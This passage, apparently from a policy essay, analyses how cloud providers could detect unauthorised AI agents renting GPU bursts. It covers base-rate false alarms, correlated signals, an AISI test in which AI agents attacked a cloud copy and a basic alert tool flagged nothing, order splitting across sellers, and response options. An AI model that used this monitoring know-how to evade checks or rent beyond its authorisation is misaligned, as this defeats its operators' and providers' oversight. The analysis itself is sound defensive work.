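| Cluster | Group of jobs | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
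|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, two research clusters | Smaller than one server | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Meta, two research clusters | About 4,000 GPUs | Under 1% | 12% |
| SAKURAONE | One server | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Shanghai, newer cluster | Testing models | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Shanghai, newer cluster | Training from scratch | 3.2% | 94.0% |

An order for 152 H100s takes 19 servers. The Japanese project steadily submitted jobs on 17 to 32 servers from mid-January to early March 2025, and about 86% of them ended within a week. If the project's even larger jobs behaved similarly, about one in 35 jobs on the cluster used 17 or more servers and ended within a week. Another 19-server job would have looked normal there.

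Large jobs often end early for ordinary reasons. Developers on the Japanese project set generous time limits for training runs and cancelled them once the models stopped improving, and cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time. At the Shanghai laboratory, about 40% of jobs failed, mostly soon after they started. Some large jobs are short by design, such as a standard speed test that Konishi and colleagues ran on 784 GPUs for six and a half minutes.

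Rules can shorten jobs too. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found no job longer than 48 hours on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, because its operators don't allow longer ones. Researchers also tend to submit jobs in bursts. These bursts accounted for most of the long waits on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026).

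A job can be much shorter than the rental it runs on. A company may rent a cluster for a year and run thousands of two-minute jobs on it, and the provider's billing records will show one long rental. Records of virtual machines are closer to what a provider bills for. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of virtual machines in Google's cloud ran for less than an hour, although the longer-lived ones used 98% of the processor time. *How Different are the Cloud Workloads?* (Qin, Ma and colleagues) groups Azure machines by how long they lasted, and puts 81% of those in the public cloud in the shortest group. Neither figure is specific to GPU machines. No public record seems to show how many GPU rentals are both large and short, so the figure of one in 35, which comes from one unusual customer, is only a hint.

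A provider also can't tell at launch that a rental will be short, because the first hour of a one-day rental can look exactly like the first hour of a year-long one. Ling and colleagues found that machines with the same features can run for very different lengths of time. On average, a new machine ran for about five hours, but one that had already run for a day ran for another four days.

Comparing an account with its own past works better than comparing it with the average customer. *Resource Central*, a Microsoft study of Azure, found that a customer's history predicts some kinds of behaviour accurately. But Qin and colleagues found that Microsoft's own services, which are usually steady, occasionally create a very large number of machines within an hour.

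### Orders placed by software

Software was ordering computing capacity automatically before AI agents existed. The number of machines in Azure's public cloud rises and falls each day mostly because customers use autoscaling, in which software adds machines when a website gets busy and removes them afterwards. At Meta, scheduling software automatically restarted one 1,024-GPU job 35 times after machines failed, and interrupted other jobs 548 times to make room for it. Nobody had to request the GPUs again for these restarts.

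Authorised AI agents now buy cloud services too. Cloudflare (2026), which sells web hosting and related services, announced in April that agents could open accounts, start paid subscriptions and register domain names for their users. In November, AWS updated its Marketplace, an online shop for business software, so that companies can give agents a budget and choose which purchases need a person's approval. In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, Shao (2026) quotes an executive at the compliance company Vanta who expects people to stay involved in deals worth seven figures or more, which is at least 100 times the price of a $10,000 GPU rental.

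Neither announcement covers GPU rental, but both suggest that agents will do more of the buying. As they do, an order placed by software, even a large one at three in the morning, becomes weaker evidence of an unauthorised agent.

A cloud provider can learn more from knowing who is behind the agent. In Cloudflare's scheme, the payment company Stripe confirms the user's identity and limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit. At the October price, $100 would rent an eight-H100 server for about four and a half hours. If a GPU seller joined the scheme, the default limit would stop a 152-GPU burst but not a $19 fine-tuning job.

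### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a large provider sees 100,000 bursts in a year and unauthorised agents are behind 10 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The provider runs an order check, which looks at the size of each order and the account's history. The check catches 90% of the unauthorised bursts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

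Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, even though the check sounds accurate, because the base rate (the share of all cases that the provider is looking for) is only one in 10,000. A small percentage of the bursts from ordinary customers therefore far outnumbers all the bursts from unauthorised agents. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, staff would spend about 500 hours a year to find nine agents.

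A false-alarm rate of 1% is consistent with careful engineering. Meta's engineers tuned their tests for faulty hardware so that fewer than 1% of successful jobs had a failed test, and hardware faults are much easier to define than unauthorised purchases.

The provider can improve matters by adding a usage check, which looks at what the machines do after launch. Say it catches 80% of unauthorised bursts and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, and staff respond only when both checks raise an alarm. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the result is

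9 × 0.8 ≈ 7 true alarms

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 false alarms.

About a quarter of the 27 alarms are now real, and staff can review them all in two working days. But the provider now misses about three unauthorised agents instead of one.

All of this depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. The table uses the same two checks throughout and varies only the number of unauthorised bursts.

| Unauthorised bursts per 100,000 | Alarms that are real, order check only | Alarms that are real, both checks |
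|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 97% |

While unauthorised rentals are rare, a provider has to choose between checks that raise many false alarms and checks that miss many of the rentals. The same checks would work much better if unauthorised rentals became common.

A provider can't easily build a better test because it has few examples to learn from. Ling and colleagues trained software to predict which machines would run for more than a week. It identified 70% of them, and 99% of the machines it picked did run that long. But Google had about a million past examples with known outcomes to train it on. Providers have published hardly any confirmed cases of unauthorised agents renting machines, and none of a large GPU burst.

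### Signals with a common cause

The two checks together leave only 20 false alarms if an ordinary customer wrongly flagged by the order check is no more likely than other ordinary customers to be flagged by the usage check. This is rarely true. A single deadline may lead a start-up to place its largest order ever, use GPUs for the first time, ask for more quota and run the machines at full load all night, producing four signals with the same cause.

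If half the customers the order check wrongly flags also fail the usage check, 500 false alarms remain instead of 20. Only 1.4% of the alarms are then real, barely better than with the order check alone.

Such signals can be closely linked, as they were in the Japanese cluster. The median job on 17 to 32 servers kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the median job on one server. A usage check for busy GPUs would therefore mostly flag large jobs, which the order check would already have flagged for their size.

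A useful second check must rely on something a deadline doesn't change. One good example is asking the account's owner whether they approved the rental. An owner who placed a rush order will confirm it, but one whose company's agent rented 60 machines on its own initiative will probably say no.

### A test of detection in a working cloud

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether monitoring tools notice an AI agent at work in a cloud environment. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used leading AI models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform on AWS. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the original.

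Each attack started with an ordinary researcher's access and aimed to gain wider permissions, read other researchers' data or steal login credentials. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in model fees.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it. It detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

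AISI was testing for break-ins, though, and the agents didn't try to rent GPUs. An agent using permissions it already has to order machines would not need to try one credential after another, so the advanced system might have had less to detect. But a bill for 19 GPU servers is more conspicuous than a few unusual logins. The institute tested two products in one environment and doesn't report how many actions each missed, how long the alerts took or how often the products flag innocent work. The result is a good reason not to rely on a basic alerting product, but it doesn't give a detection rate for burst rentals.

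The exercise also showed that false alarms can take up a lot of staff time. When staff used a model to look for flaws in the platform's source code, it reported more "high" and "critical" problems than the other methods did. Many were harmless or impossible to exploit, but only the most experienced engineers could tell which. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time.

### Purchases split between sellers

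American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers make several smaller deposits so that no single one triggers a report, a practice known as structuring. This is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. Banks must add together the cash transactions that they know one person has made in a day, and must report patterns that look like structuring.

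A cloud provider could do the same for its own customers by adding up orders from accounts that share an owner, but it can't add up purchases made elsewhere. Ansari describes billing records as the monitoring method readiest to use, and names this limit as the method's main gap.

Splitting an order among several sellers is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than splitting cash into three deposits of $9,000, because computing customers more often have a good reason to do it. They use several sellers to get a better price, to find scarce GPUs or to protect themselves from an outage. Qin and colleagues cite an industry report in which 89% of cloud customers used more than one provider.

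There is no general reporting threshold for GPU rentals of this size, so a customer who splits an order isn't evading one. If a government set a threshold, it would also need a rule for deciding which purchases are related and should be added together.

### Sharing records between providers

American banks can tell each other about suspected money laundering, and the law protects them from lawsuits if they follow certain rules. They also send their reports to a single government agency, which can connect deposits at different banks. Cloud companies could similarly warn each other about accounts they had closed for abuse, or send totals for each customer to a central body that added them up.

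If sellers shared only confirmed cases of abuse, they would expose fewer innocent customers but miss any agent that nobody had caught yet. Adding up each customer's purchases centrally could reveal a large purchase spread over several sellers, if the sellers could tell it was the same customer.

Bank reports are also slow. An American bank has 15 days to report a large cash transaction and usually 30 to report a suspicious one. A similar system for cloud sellers would help investigators but could not stop a one-day burst. To stop one, sellers would have to share information within minutes, and somebody would have to be ready to act on it.

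Rental records are sensitive because the number of GPUs a company rents, and when, can show that it is about to launch a product or is running out of money. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that tools for monitoring advanced chips could also be used to spy unreasonably on legitimate users. A central database of GPU customers would carry the same risk and would also be a target for thieves.

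Sharing records between providers could also harm competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out GPUs and also develop AI models, so they could learn from shared records what a rival was doing on another provider's machines. Small sellers might struggle to pay for a reporting system that the largest companies could easily afford. Heim and colleagues expect their own proposals to have little effect on competition because they would apply only to providers and customers working at the largest scale. That reasoning would not apply to a scheme that covered $10,000 rentals, because it would include a great many small firms.

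A central body could reduce these drawbacks by collecting only GPU-hours and a customer identifier, deleting them after a month and never showing one provider another's figures. I would still start with confirmed abuse. Central totals would not help detect the cheapest dangerous rental, a single server running an open-weight model, because that purchase isn't split across providers.

### Matching the response to the evidence

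Since most alarms will be false, the response should depend on how much harm it would do to an innocent customer. A response pays for itself on average if

harm prevented per real case > harm per mistake × (false alarms ÷ true alarms).

Assume that a short delay costs an innocent customer $50 and an account suspension costs $5,000; these figures are also invented. With the order check alone, there are about 111 false alarms for every true one, so a delay is worthwhile if stopping an unauthorised agent is worth more than about $5,600, and a suspension if it is worth more than about $560,000. With both checks and independent errors, there are about 2.8 false alarms for every true one, and the threshold for suspension falls to about $14,000. A provider can therefore act on weak evidence if the action does little harm to innocent customers.

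| Response | Harm to an innocent customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short hold before the machines start | A delay, or an outage if a busy website needed them | Achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time to check |
| Fresh confirmation by the account's owner | A minute's interruption, or a night's delay if the owner is asleep | Fails if the agent owns the account or can read the owner's messages |
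| Spending cap | Work stops when the money runs out | Doesn't stop jobs that cost less than the cap |
| Human review | Hours of delay and questions about private work | A convincing lie may satisfy the reviewer |
| Suspension | Lost work, and perhaps a business that stops running | The agent may go to another seller |

A provider should not interfere with an agent that is acting within its instructions. The easiest way to avoid interfering is for the operator to state in advance how much the agent may rent. The provider would then accept orders below that amount without a check, and would have fewer innocent bursts of rental to investigate.

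A spending cap and fresh confirmation are the appropriate controls for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The operator is best placed to prevent the purchase because it knows what it asked for and can limit the agent's permissions and budget before any job starts. If the owner refuses to confirm an unusually large order, the provider should block the agent's credential but leave the company's other machines running, since suspending the whole account would punish the victim.

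This works only if the agent has its own credential. Stripe now lets platforms issue credentials with limited permissions for setting up services, and has said it will add more security features for agents that act on their own.

Confirmation and voluntary caps are useless against an agent with no accountable operator, because the agent controls both. The provider has to rely on a low starting limit, a hold on unusually large first orders and a review by a person who asks for evidence that is hard to fake. If the answers are poor, the provider can suspend the account. It should pause the machines and keep their disks where possible, so that investigators can examine them and an innocent customer can recover their work.

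The provider is usually the only party that can stop this last kind of agent in time. No operator is checking the bill, and a government agency is unlikely to hear about a one-day rental before it ends. But the provider has little commercial reason to look closely at a customer that has paid.

Heim and colleagues argue that the law should require cloud providers to keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, enforce rules by restricting access. Those duties were designed with frontier AI developers in mind and would be much harder to justify for every small customer. Governments could pass a lighter law that requires large sellers to have someone on call who can pause a suspicious order, protects those sellers from lawsuits when they pause orders in good faith, and gives customers a quick way to appeal.
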